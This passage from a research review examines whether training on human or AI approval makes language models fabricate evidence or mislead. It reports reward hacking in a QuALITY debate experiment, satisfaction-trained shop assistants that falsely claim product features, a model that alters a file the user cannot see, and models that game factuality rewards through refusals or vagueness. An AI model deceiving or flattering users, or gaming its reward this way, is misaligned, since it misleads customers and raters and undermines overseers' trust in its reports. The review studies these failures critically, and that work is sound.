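Chandna and colleagues then gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model. To make room for it, they replaced Llama 2 7B with Llama 3.1 8B, which can take in 128,000 tokens. They also rewrote the prompts so that the policy reasoned before it answered. The new prompts tell the policy that a checker will mark each quotation as verified or unverified and that unverified ones will lower its score, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations.

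With these changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during RLHF, whereas in the original it stayed at about 50. (A training curve in the appendix starts at 36 per cent and ends at 70.) When the answer was in the text and the reward model could see the text, training on predicted approval taught the model to be right more often.

To find out which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes one part of a change to see its effect. They kept the new model and prompts but shortened the texts again and took the passage away from the reward model. Accuracy then barely rose above chance, so access to the full text accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose. They define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, so by their definition it had disappeared even without access to the full text.

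When the ablation reintroduced both faults, the cut texts and the missing passage, the reward hacking did not come back. This does not fit the summary by Chandna and colleagues, which says the reward hacking was "entirely due" to those faults. Either the newer model or the new prompts must have removed it, but they did not test these separately. They mention a tight academic budget, as each run with full texts took eight high-end graphics processors about three days. They argue that the original result is fragile in either case, because it disappears with a change of model or a modest change to the prompts.

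The critique's definition also leaves out much of what Wen and colleagues claimed. Their main evidence was that raters accepted more wrong answers, and a small drop in accuracy was secondary. A model whose accuracy stays near 50 per cent can become steadily more persuasive, but the critique's definition would not count that as reward hacking.

Several things remain untested:

- **The human study.** Chandna and colleagues did not have anyone judge the corrected model's arguments. It still got 28 per cent of its answers wrong, and nobody knows whether those wrong answers were more or less convincing than before.
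- **The task-specific reward model.** They reran only the general one. They expect the task-specific one to have the same problems, because it never saw the passages even while it was learning to imitate raters.
- **The fabrications.** They did not count invented quotations in any of their runs, though the new prompts, with their penalty for unverified quotations, might well have reduced them.

They examined the programming task only briefly, and found that the code had cut about a third of the problem descriptions short.

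### The authors' reply

In their reply, Wen and colleagues say they deliberately built the flaws into the reward models to simulate poor human supervision. People with limited time can't check a long article for every answer, and a reward model without the article is in a similar position. Earlier debate experiments on QuALITY also used judges who had not read the text. Wen and colleagues point out that they never prompted or fine-tuned the model to deceive anyone, or explicitly rewarded it for doing so, and they argue that an exploitable reward does not make the deception intentional. They also say that popular reinforcement learning software cuts texts too, and that many companies have less computing power than the leading laboratories and may still face the problem.

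The reply is persuasive about intentions. Rewarding arguments without checking them against the source is flawed, but it does not instruct a model to invent quotations, and the inventions that fooled people were still a by-product. Wen and colleagues concede that intention is a spectrum and that people could disagree about where to draw the line. Chandna and colleagues do disagree, arguing that the set-up was unrealistic enough to put the experiment among the earlier studies that induced misleading behaviour on purpose.

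The reply is much less persuasive about realism. The paper presents its set-up as a standard RLHF pipeline and contrasts it with earlier studies that relied on unusual engineering. It doesn't mention that the policy saw a tenth of each text or that the reward model saw none of it, which most readers would consider important. The comparison with a hurried judge is also loose, because a rater with three minutes and the passage can look up at least one quotation, while the reward model couldn't look up any. The judges in the earlier debate experiments lacked the text too, but as Chandna and colleagues note, they had other help, such as debates between opposing sides and a tool that certified quotations.

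### What survives

The faults in the code affected how the models came to write their arguments, but the critique does not invalidate the measurements on people. Raters who had the whole passage and a financial incentive to be accurate accepted far more wrong answers from the trained models than from the initial one.

The paper's broader claim, that this behaviour emerges naturally from ordinary RLHF, is no longer well supported. Chandna and colleagues think the reported effects are probably much larger than a realistic pipeline would produce. Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a single reward model and involves no human raters. They do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

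The result applies to situations where the policy cannot know the answer and the judge cannot check it. Training on the judge's approval then drives the policy towards support that merely sounds right, and some of that support will be invented. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, which studies what goes wrong when raters see only part of what a model does, names the experiment as the closest work to its own. It also describes a related case, in which a model changes a file that the user can't see to make a false answer appear true. Reinforcement learning strengthens this behaviour because the reward depends only on what the user can see.

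Outside the laboratory, the same situation probably arises whenever a user asks about something obscure, because the policy never learned the fact and a reward model that doesn't look anything up doesn't know it either. The reward model's scores can then be wrong. In one experiment, for example, Kang and colleagues' reward models learned to overrate unfamiliar answers. Most training data also include many questions that the model can answer and the judge can assess, and the corrected run suggests that on those questions, correct answers earn more reward than answers that only sound right. The pressure to fabricate should therefore be strongest on questions that the model can't answer and the judge can't check. Neither team counted invented details before and after training, separately for questions the model can and cannot answer, which would be needed to test this.

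## False product claims before and after training for user satisfaction

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an assistant in a simulated shop claimed that a product had the feature a customer wanted, before and after training that rewarded customer satisfaction. The experiment controlled what the assistant could see about each product, so it could separate claims that went beyond the assistant's information from claims that contradicted it.

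### The Marketplace experiment

In each scenario, a customer chooses among three products of the same type, such as televisions or vacuum cleaners. The customer sees their prices and has one firm requirement, for example 8K resolution. The assistant also has a list of eight features for each product, with some entries marked "not specified". The customer has to ask the assistant which products qualify.

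Liang and colleagues took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions of its entry, in which the feature the customer wanted was present, absent or not specified. Customers would be happiest to get the feature at the lowest price, so falsely claiming that this product has it should please them most. Another language model then recorded whether each reply described the feature as present, absent or uncertain.

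The experiment used two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. In an earlier paper, *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had trained both to win satisfaction ratings. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B before and after that training.

| Feature in the assistant's data | Claimed present | Left uncertain | Claimed absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% → 97.8% | 8.8% → 1.0% | 3.7% → 1.2% |
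| Not specified | 20.9% → 84.5% | 62.3% → 9.7% | 16.8% → 5.8% |
| Absent | 11.8% → 67.9% | 26.3% → 6.3% | 61.9% → 25.8% |

Llama-2-7B changed in much the same way. The rate at which it claimed the feature was present rose from 22.3 to 79.1 per cent when the data did not specify it, and from 18.8 to 70.9 per cent when the data showed it was absent.

The three versions were equally common, so the table also shows how often a "yes" was correct. When Llama-3-8B claimed that a product had the feature, the claim matched the product's data 73 per cent of the time before training. After training it matched 39 per cent of the time, only slightly better than the 33 per cent a customer would get by picking a product at random (calculated from the table).

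### Guesses and contradictions

One reply in the earlier paper contains both kinds of false claim. The assistant recommended the cheapest television, at $1,010, and wrote that it had 8K resolution and supported HDR (a wider range of brightness) and 3D films. The assistant's data listed HDR but did not specify the resolution, so the 8K claim was a guess. The 3D claim contradicted the data, which showed that the set could not play 3D films. The simulated customer bought the set because of the 8K claim.

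A guess about an unspecified feature is a fabrication even if it turns out to be right, because the assistant stated it as a fact with nothing to support it. Language models guess when they lack information, as the birthday example showed. That could explain why Llama-3-8B guessed at all, but it does not explain the direction of the guesses. Before training, the model guessed on 38 per cent of the unspecified features, and 55 per cent of those guesses were that the feature was present. After training, it guessed on 90 per cent, and 94 per cent of those guesses were that the feature was present (calculated from the table).

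Missing knowledge cannot explain the contradictions, because the correct answer was in the assistant's prompt, but misreading can explain some of them. Llama-3-8B contradicted its prompt 11.8 per cent of the time before training, when it had no obvious reason to please the customer. But it gave the right answer for 61.9 per cent of the absent features before training and only 25.8 per cent afterwards, so either training damaged its ability to read the list or the model stopped reporting the list's contents accurately.

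Liang and colleagues conclude that training increased false claims more when the feature was unspecified than when it was absent. This holds in percentage points (64 against 56) and in odds, which their statistical test compares. As a multiple, however, false claims grew more when the feature was absent, nearly sixfold against fourfold. The results therefore only partly fit the pattern the QuALITY experiment suggested, that models fabricate most when they can't know the answer. When the customer had no way to check, having the right answer did little to keep the assistant from making false claims.

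### The Bullshit Index

To find out whether training had confused the models or had loosened the link between what they held to be true and what they claimed, Liang and colleagues devised a measure called the Bullshit Index. The name comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. The index needs two numbers for each product:

- The belief, p, is the probability that the model gives to "yes" when researchers ask it directly whether the product has the feature.
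- The claim, y, is 1 if the assistant told the customer that the product had the feature, and 0 if it did not.

The index is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between them:

index = 1 − |r|, where r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(q(1 − q))

M₁ is the average belief for products that the assistant claimed had the feature, and M₀ is the average for the others. s is the standard deviation of the beliefs, and q is the share of products in the first group. An index near 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely, and an index near 1 means that claims and beliefs are unrelated.

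Suppose the model's beliefs that each of four products has the feature are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 (made-up numbers), with a standard deviation of 0.354. An honest assistant would claim the feature only for the first two products, so M₁ is 0.85, M₀ is 0.15 and q is 0.5. The correlation is 0.7 / 0.354 × 0.5 = 0.99, and the index is 0.01.

| Assistant's behaviour | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | r | Index |
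|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its beliefs | yes | yes | no | no | +0.99 | 0.01 |
| Says yes unless belief is very low | yes | yes | yes | no | +0.65 | 0.35 |
| Ignores its beliefs | yes | no | no | yes | 0 | 1.00 |
| Says the opposite of its beliefs | no | no | yes | yes | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Always says yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | undefined | undefined |

A consistent liar gets the same index as an honest assistant, because a liar's claims also depend on its beliefs. Liang and colleagues intended this, and they use the sign of r to tell the two apart.

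On the original 1,200 scenarios, the index rose from 0.379 before training to 0.665 after it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.216 to 0.355 for the increase. The correlation between belief and claim therefore fell from about 0.62 to about 0.34. Liang and colleagues also plotted how often the models claimed a feature at each level of belief, and found that claims increased most where belief was low. They conclude that the models became "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than they became confused about it.

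The index did rise, but "indifference" is only one possible explanation. In the second row of the made-up table, the assistant still orders its claims perfectly by belief and just needs less confidence to say yes, yet its index rises from 0.01 to 0.35. A model that had become more willing to please could therefore show a similar rise to one that had stopped using its beliefs. The index is also undefined for an assistant that always says yes, which is the behaviour this training was pushing the models towards.

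The measure of belief is also crude because its question offered only "yes" and "no", so a model with no information about a feature still had to lean one way. The question about the assistant's claim had a third option for uncertainty. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the belief probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. The index is therefore more informative when a model contradicted information it had than when it guessed.

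### Smaller rises outside the shop

Liang and colleagues also counted four kinds of misleading language in the replies: empty rhetoric (fluent language with no substance), paltering (true statements used to mislead), weasel words (vague qualifiers such as "experts believe") and unverified claims (confident assertions without evidence). Unverified claims are the closest to fabricated specifics, but the category is wider because it includes true claims made without support.

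Besides Marketplace, the researchers used two sets of prompts. BullshitEval, which they wrote, has 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of assistant, such as a car salesperson or a financial adviser. Political Neutrality covers political opinions, conspiracy theories and universal rights. The table shows how much the share of replies with each kind of language rose after training. The researchers give the rises as percentages, but the figures appear to be percentage points.

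| Kind of language | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified claims | +55.6 | +9.4 | +4.2 |
| Paltering | +57.8 | +7.9 | +4.1 |
| Empty rhetoric | +39.8 | +9.4 | +6.1 |
| Weasel words | +26.8 | +9.9 | +9.8 |

The models had trained only on shopping conversations, so some of the habit carried over to other subjects, but most of it did not.

Liang and colleagues also scored the outcome of each purchase in the shop and used a regression to estimate how much each of the four kinds of language harmed customers. An unverified claim lowered the score by 0.58 before training and 0.53 after it, a difference that could easily be chance, although such claims became far more common. Paltering also became more common, and the amount by which it lowered the score rose from 0.49 to 0.89. Wen and colleagues had found that wrong answers became more convincing after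 training, but on this measure the unverified claims did not.

OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, assigned all of these labels. To check it, Liang and colleagues had 1,200 people label 30 BullshitEval replies, with ten people for each combination of reply and category. The people barely agreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.18 for unverified claims and for empty rhetoric, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words. The low agreement on unverified claims is not surprising, because the labellers saw only the conversation and not the assistant's instructions, so they often could not know which claims had support.

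The model's labels matched the majority vote for 90 per cent of the replies (27 of 30) on unverified claims, 83 per cent on weasel words, and 70 per cent on each of the other two. Where at least 80 per cent of the labellers agreed, the model always matched them, but the paper does not give the number of such cases. In a further study, 300 people who saw the model's labels and its reasons agreed with 89 to 96 per cent of the labels. Liang and colleagues accept that seeing the reasons probably influenced these answers.

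These problems affect the four categories much more than the false product claims. In the controlled Marketplace scenarios, the researchers set the correct answer themselves, and the judging model had only the easier task of deciding whether a reply claimed that a feature was present. The paper reports no human check of these judgments.

The index values for BullshitEval need more caution. The paper gives 0.952 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.987 for GPT-4o, neither of which had the shopping training. Under the paper's formula, the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give 0.52 and 0.87. The printed index values fit correlations a tenth as large, so someone probably misplaced a decimal point. The values also come only from scenarios in which the assistant had negative information to disclose. Its beliefs probably varied little across these scenarios, which alone would weaken a correlation.

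### Satisfaction before and after the outcome

In the earlier paper, the training ratings came from a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, rather than from people. The model played a customer who talked to the chatbots of two stores, decided what to buy, and then chose the store with the more satisfactory service. For each type of scenario, the researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons and used 10,000 for training. Strictly speaking, this is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

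Besides the usual procedure with a reward model, the researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from the comparisons themselves.

The researchers compared two kinds of feedback. With immediate feedback, the customer judged the service at the end of the conversation, before finding out whether the product was suitable. With hindsight feedback, the customer judged the service only after buying a product and learning whether it met the requirement. A language model simulated the purchase and its outcome.

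They scored each purchase by its "true utility". Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score is 1. The satisfaction ratings also run from −1 to 1.

| Llama-2-7B, usual RLHF procedure | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
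| Immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight feedback | 0.41 | +0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original five-point scale. Its instructions reserved the top mark for "clear, accurate, and highly helpful information", but the simulated customer could not tell which information was accurate. Only an unsuitable purchase can lower the utility, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 per cent of the conversations ended with one.

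At the end of a conversation, a customer rates what they expect to get, and the assistant can raise that expectation by claiming that the product has a feature. The claim no longer helps once the customer has the product, because it doesn't change what the product can do. The method therefore doesn't need a very accurate simulation, as long as the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's reply. When the researchers used Llama-2-7B itself to simulate the outcomes, average utility was still 0.12.

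Hindsight did not make the assistant fully honest, because a false claim could still earn a reward if the outcome did not expose it. In the version that produced these results, the customer learned only about the product it had bought. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The assistant's data listed two, at $950 and $770, but it said only the $950 one qualified. The customer bought it and, having no information about the other, was satisfied that it met the requirement.

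The researchers also ran a study with 200 people, who talked to versions of Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on one kind of feedback or the other. Each person had a requirement and chose a product or left without buying. They rated the service from 1 to 5, and rated it again after the buyers learned whether their product was suitable. Buyers could also return the product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
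|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both assistants, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful one.

### How far shopping advice stands for ordinary RLHF

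As in ordinary RLHF, the rater in the shop lacks information that the model has or could have had, and judges the answer before anything depends on it. Liang and colleagues say that, as far as they know, developers train shopping chatbots on customers' ratings of the conversation and not on what happens afterwards. The same problem arises when a rater judges medical or legal advice and never learns how it turned out.

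The simulated customer probably exaggerated the reward for false claims. It gave almost perfect ratings to the assistant trained on immediate feedback, whereas people who used a similar assistant rated it 3.74, only 0.05 higher than the other assistant. So small a difference doesn't show that people's ratings would have pushed a model towards false claims as strongly as the simulated ratings did. The researchers checked the simulated customer against people and found that its choice between two stores matched the majority's in all ten scenarios. But ten matches out of ten are also consistent with a true rate as low as about 74 per cent (one-sided 95 per cent limit).

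The training was also unusually narrow. Every comparison concerned a customer with one requirement who could not check the answer, so false claims that pleased the customer were rarely penalized. A developer's usual data would also include questions where correct answers are rewarded more, as in the corrected QuALITY run. The smaller rises on BullshitEval and Political Neutrality show how the narrow training affected other subjects, but they do not show what training on a broad mixture would do.

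Liang and colleagues call the models before this training "base" models, but their replies already include greetings and offers of further help, like a finished chatbot's. Meta had therefore probably put them through its own RLHF. If so, the rise from 20.9 to 84.5 per cent is the effect of further training on one reward, and the 20.9 per cent reflects ordinary RLHF.

Acting as a shop assistant may make a model's claims less reliable even without training for user satisfaction. When Liang and colleagues prompted commercial models to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, unverified claims rose by 26.1 points for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Training a model to sell would combine that conflict of interest with the reward for pleasing customers.

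Most of the false answers counted in the experiment had no invented evidence behind them. One pair of replies about vacuum cleaners suggests that training on satisfaction does not always lead to more precise detail. Before training, the assistant correctly recommended a vacuum with a HEPA filter and added that such filters capture 99.97 per cent of particles as small as 0.3 microns, which is the real standard. After training, it promoted a cheaper vacuum whose filter type was not specified, saying that it "may meet your requirement" and was a popular choice among customers. Nothing in the assistant's data mentioned popularity, and the claim was too vague for the customer to check.

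## Factual error rates under different training rewards

Training for customer satisfaction made the Marketplace assistants claim far more features that the products did not have. Other researchers have compared models on ordinary questions before and after approval training, and some found fewer factual errors after training. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the kind of task, the baseline model, and the effect of training on answer length.

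### Early comparisons

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. They tested both on closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text. GPT-3 made up information 41 per cent of the time, and InstructGPT 21 per cent.

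The halving combines two steps, because OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers written by people before applying reinforcement learning. In the company's announcement of the models, which combined models of several sizes, the rate of invented information was about 41 per cent for GPT-3, fell to 8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning, and rose to 17 per cent after RLHF. The supervised model may have had a lower rate because its answers were short. In a separate test of offensive language, Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it was writing very short or broken answers, and a short answer has little room for invention.

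Raters can check a summary against its source, but the Marketplace customers had nothing to check the assistant's claims against. Ouyang and colleagues also tested their models on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that come without a source text and invite popular misconceptions. InstructGPT's written answers were slightly more truthful than GPT-3's, except for one small version that did slightly worse. The researchers had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that this taught the model to hedge, sometimes too much. Its hedged answers could still contain invented details. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT said "some experts" believe that eating a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state, then added that no hard evidence supports the theory.

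Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, got the opposite result on TruthfulQA. They trained four open models, with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters, on about 100,000 examples from a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic. Accuracy fell by 25 per cent on average, apparently relative to each model's starting accuracy. The models had to pick one of four or five options, so they could not gain by declining to comment and had no opportunity to invent supporting detail. Most of the fall came from the supervised step, in which the models learned to imitate preferred replies written by a language model. The result is therefore better evidence about small models copying AI-written text than about optimising for approval.

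Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, found that RLHF reduced factual errors in two open models, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B. They tested the models on 1,000 questions in five subject areas. The share of answers with at least one false statement fell in every area for both models, but by very different amounts. For Alpaca, it fell from 79 to 64 per cent in education and from 65 to 55 per cent on general-knowledge questions, but only from 48 to 47 per cent in science.

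The preferences in that study came from GPT-4 rather than ordinary raters. GPT-4 listed the false statements in each answer and rewrote it, up to five times, until it found none, and the reward model learned to prefer the rewritten version. The improvement therefore shows what can happen when the judge looks for errors, which a hurried rater may not do. GPT-4 also counted the errors in the final test, so neither the training nor the test would have caught a mistake it could not recognise. People who checked a sample of its judgments agreed with more than 91 per cent of them in every subject area.

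### Answer length

Li, Chen and colleagues also noticed that their models became more concise, which by itself would reduce the number of answers containing an error. If each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims has a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of containing an error, and an answer with 40 claims has an 87 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^40). The error rate per claim in the longer answer would have to fall to about 1.3 per cent for the two answers to be equally likely to contain an error. If raters prefer fuller answers, approval training can therefore increase the number of answers that contain an error without raising the error rate per claim.

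Two older OpenAI models seem to show this effect. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning. Li, Chen and colleagues tested both on their full set of 8,770 questions. The share of answers with at least one false statement was 38 per cent for text-davinci-002 and 55 per cent for text-davinci-003, but the average share of false statements within an answer was almost the same, at 17.2 and 17.6 per cent. These figures are averages over the five subject areas, calculated from the published table. The researchers do not give the number of statements per answer for each model, but they note that models that write fewer facts have fewer answers with errors.

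The formula probably overstates the effect of length somewhat, because snowballing concentrates errors in fewer answers.

### Rewards for a correct final answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers often train them with an outcome reward, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. This suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check the result. The model doesn't have to persuade a rater, so the reward doesn't favour convincing evidence. But the reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can score 1 with invented facts in its reasoning.

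Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that outcome rewards increase hallucination, and they give three reasons:

- **Noisy updates.** With a reward of 1 or 0, the model learns only from correct answers. If it is right once in 100 attempts, 99 attempts teach it nothing and one produces a large change. By their formula, the random variation in each update is then about ten times the size of the average update, whereas the two are equal for a model that is right half the time.
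- **Forced variety.** To find correct answers at all, the model has to keep trying different ones, and most of these are wrong.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing in training pushes it towards a different answer.

The third reason explains why training might fail to remove an error, but not why it would add new ones. The second reason best explains an increase in errors, because it leads the model to keep guessing.

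Their experiments don't isolate the effect of the outcome reward. They found more hallucination in six reasoning models than in similar models that do not reason, but four of the six had no large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Those four were distilled, meaning they learned by imitating the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model not among the six, did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, for example with 62 against 59 per cent truthful answers on TruthfulQA. On another of the tests, where the model chooses the correct answer from two candidates, a distilled model scored 11.6 per cent. Guessing would give 50, so something other than invented facts must have gone wrong, perhaps a failure to give a usable choice.

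Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, dispute the general finding. They grouped reasoning models by how they were trained. Four models that had learned from examples of long reasoning before reinforcement learning answered more short factual questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts. Models that had skipped either step mostly answered fewer correctly. In the worst case, a model trained with reinforcement learning alone, accuracy fell from 45.4 to 15.5 per cent on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. A fall that large looks more like general damage than a habit of inventing facts. Yao and colleagues found that such models tended to repeat the same flawed idea in different words, or to give a final answer that did not match their own reasoning.

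The favourable group is weaker evidence than it seems. The baseline for one of its four models was the same model with reasoning switched off, which tests the effect of reasoning on an answer but not the effect of training. The baselines for two others were finished chat models, because the true starting point was unavailable or too expensive to run. Only the fourth was compared with its own base version, and its accuracy rose by 0.6 points on SimpleQA and 2.7 on TriviaQA.

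In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found a clear increase in errors on longer answers. They split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, both reasoning models, had error rates about 10 and 13 percentage points higher than their counterparts. The three teams all tested DeepSeek-V3 and R1, so their results for this pair can be compared.

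| Test | What it counts | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short questions answered correctly | 23.8% | 28.5% | Yao and colleagues |
| TriviaQA | Short questions answered correctly | 76.8% | 79.0% | Yao and colleagues |
| TruthfulQA | Written answers judged truthful | 53.0% | 45.2% | Li and Ng |
| HaluEval-QA | Correct choices between two answers | 70.6% | 51.8% | Li and Ng |
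| Six long-answer sets | Claims with supporting evidence | 55.0% | 44.7% | Chen and colleagues |

The reasoning model answered more short questions correctly but supported fewer of its claims in long answers. Both results can be right because accuracy on short questions does not separate wrong answers from refusals. A model that attempts more questions can therefore give more right answers and more wrong ones.

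OpenAI's system card for o3, a safety report published with the model in April 2025, gives hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3 and 16 per cent for o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. o3 also answered more of the questions correctly, 59 per cent against 47, and OpenAI attributed both increases to o3 making more claims overall. Length doesn't explain the whole difference between R1 and V3, because R1 made fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7) and a smaller share of its claims were supported.

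The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but treats the question as open for models that have been through both stages of training. It also cites a study in which longer reasoning did not reliably make a model more accurate.

### Rewards for factual accuracy

Instead of rewarding approval or a final answer, developers can reward factual accuracy directly. In most versions, one language model splits an answer into claims and another checks each claim against documents. Chen and colleagues built such a reward for long answers and made the check fast enough to run during training, cutting it from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. Their formula is

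reward = F/(T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × W

T is the number of claims in the answer, and F is the number of those claims that have supporting evidence. W is 1 if another model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set how much detail and quality count. A badly formatted answer scores −1.

A long answer with support for 30 of its 40 claims scores 30/41 = 0.73 on the first term, and a short answer with support for all 9 of its claims scores 9/10 = 0.90. With λ at 0.1, the detail term adds 0.34 to the long answer's score and 0.23 to the short one's. If neither answer wins the quality comparison, the totals are 1.08 and 1.13, so the short answer still gets the higher reward, although it has less than a third as many supported claims.

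Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on its own most accurate answers and then trained it with several versions of the reward. The table averages the results over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

| Reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answer preferred |
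|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and quality (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second and third rewards gave the best measured balance of accuracy and detail, but GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. The trained models had learned to add true facts that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed correct facts about immigration law. The quality term stopped this, and Chen and colleagues chose the reward combining accuracy and quality for their main model.

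That model halved the number of unsupported claims, but nearly a third of its claims still had no support. An unsupported claim could be true, since the search may have missed the evidence. The researchers used only automatic judges, partly because human checks would have cost an estimated $4 per answer.

Chen and colleagues scored only the final answer, while Li and Ng also scored the reasoning. They gave each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it, and 0 otherwise, then added the average to the reward for a correct answer. Their training also encourages the words in a supported sentence even when the final answer is wrong, and discourages those in a contradicted sentence even when the answer is right. Training can therefore penalize an invented fact in the reasoning even if it leads to a correct answer.

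With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen2.5 went from 38 to 58 per cent truthful answers on TruthfulQA, and from 48 to 83 per cent correct choices on HaluEval-QA. In the second case, the model may have learned how to handle that kind of question as well as how to avoid inventing details. The questions in HaluEval-QA come from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and Li and Ng took some of their training questions from the same set.

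### Shorter, vaguer and missing answers

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter reward, which is 1 only if every claim in a long answer has support. The simplest way for a model to make fewer false claims is to make fewer claims overall, so they subtracted up to 0.2 for lack of detail to discourage very short answers.

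This penalty was too small to offset the advantage of short answers. At a 5 per cent error rate per claim, an answer with 5 claims is entirely correct 77 per cent of the time, so its average reward is about 0.57 even after the full penalty. A detailed answer with 40 claims receives no penalty, but it is entirely correct only 13 per cent of the time, so its average reward is 0.13.

The models wrote less. The table shows the effect on biographies by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One version had only its final answer checked, while the other also had to summarise its reasoning for the checker. The last two rows are calculated from the first two.

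| | Before training | Answer checked | Answer and summary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 16.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| Correct claims | 28.7% | 52.2% | 75.7% |
| Correct claims per answer | 4.8 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Incorrect claims per answer | 11.8 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

In the first version, answers lost nearly half of their correct facts along with most of the incorrect ones. In the second, answers were half as long but contained more correct facts, so shorter answers don't always lose information. Checking the whole chain of thought worked less consistently. Wang and colleagues think the checker may have counted tentative steps as false claims, even though the model later corrected them.

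The share of biographies without errors rose from 5 to 44 per cent in both versions, but Wang and colleagues count a refusal as correct because it contains no false claims. Human reviewers found that the trained Qwen3-4B refused about 30 per cent of the questions. If all of those refusals were counted as correct, the model wrote an error-free biography for only about 14 per cent of the questions.

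The same trade-off appears with short questions. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for a wrong answer, so guessing had a higher expected reward than refusing only if the guess was more than 10 per cent likely to be right. On SimpleQA, wrong answers from the version trained with only its answer checked fell from 70.6 to 5.0 per cent, but its correct answers also fell, from 2.7 to 0.7 per cent. It had learned to decline nearly every question, which is reasonable for a model that knew almost none of the answers. In a similar run with another model, refusals rose quickly in the first 40 training steps, and accuracy began to climb only after that.

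Wang and colleagues tried two stronger ways to lengthen the model's answers. Rewarding the model for giving more informative answers than its earlier version did not lengthen them, probably because the judge marked down the earlier, longer answers for their invented details. Rewarding the number of claims did lengthen them, but gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer tests.

A model can also keep its answers long but make them vague. If the vinegar answer had said that "many sailors felt better" instead of giving a recovery rate of 83 per cent, a checker would have had much less to verify. The checker that Chen and colleagues used extracts only verifiable claims, so a sentence too vague to check should not lower the score.

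Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, tried to close this gap. Their method labels each statement as correct, wrong, vague, or a hedged version of correct or wrong, and it penalises statements that the checker can't verify. It also scores how informative each statement is from 1 to 5, so it penalises false statements more heavily if they are important. The policy does this labelling and scoring itself, using reference documents.

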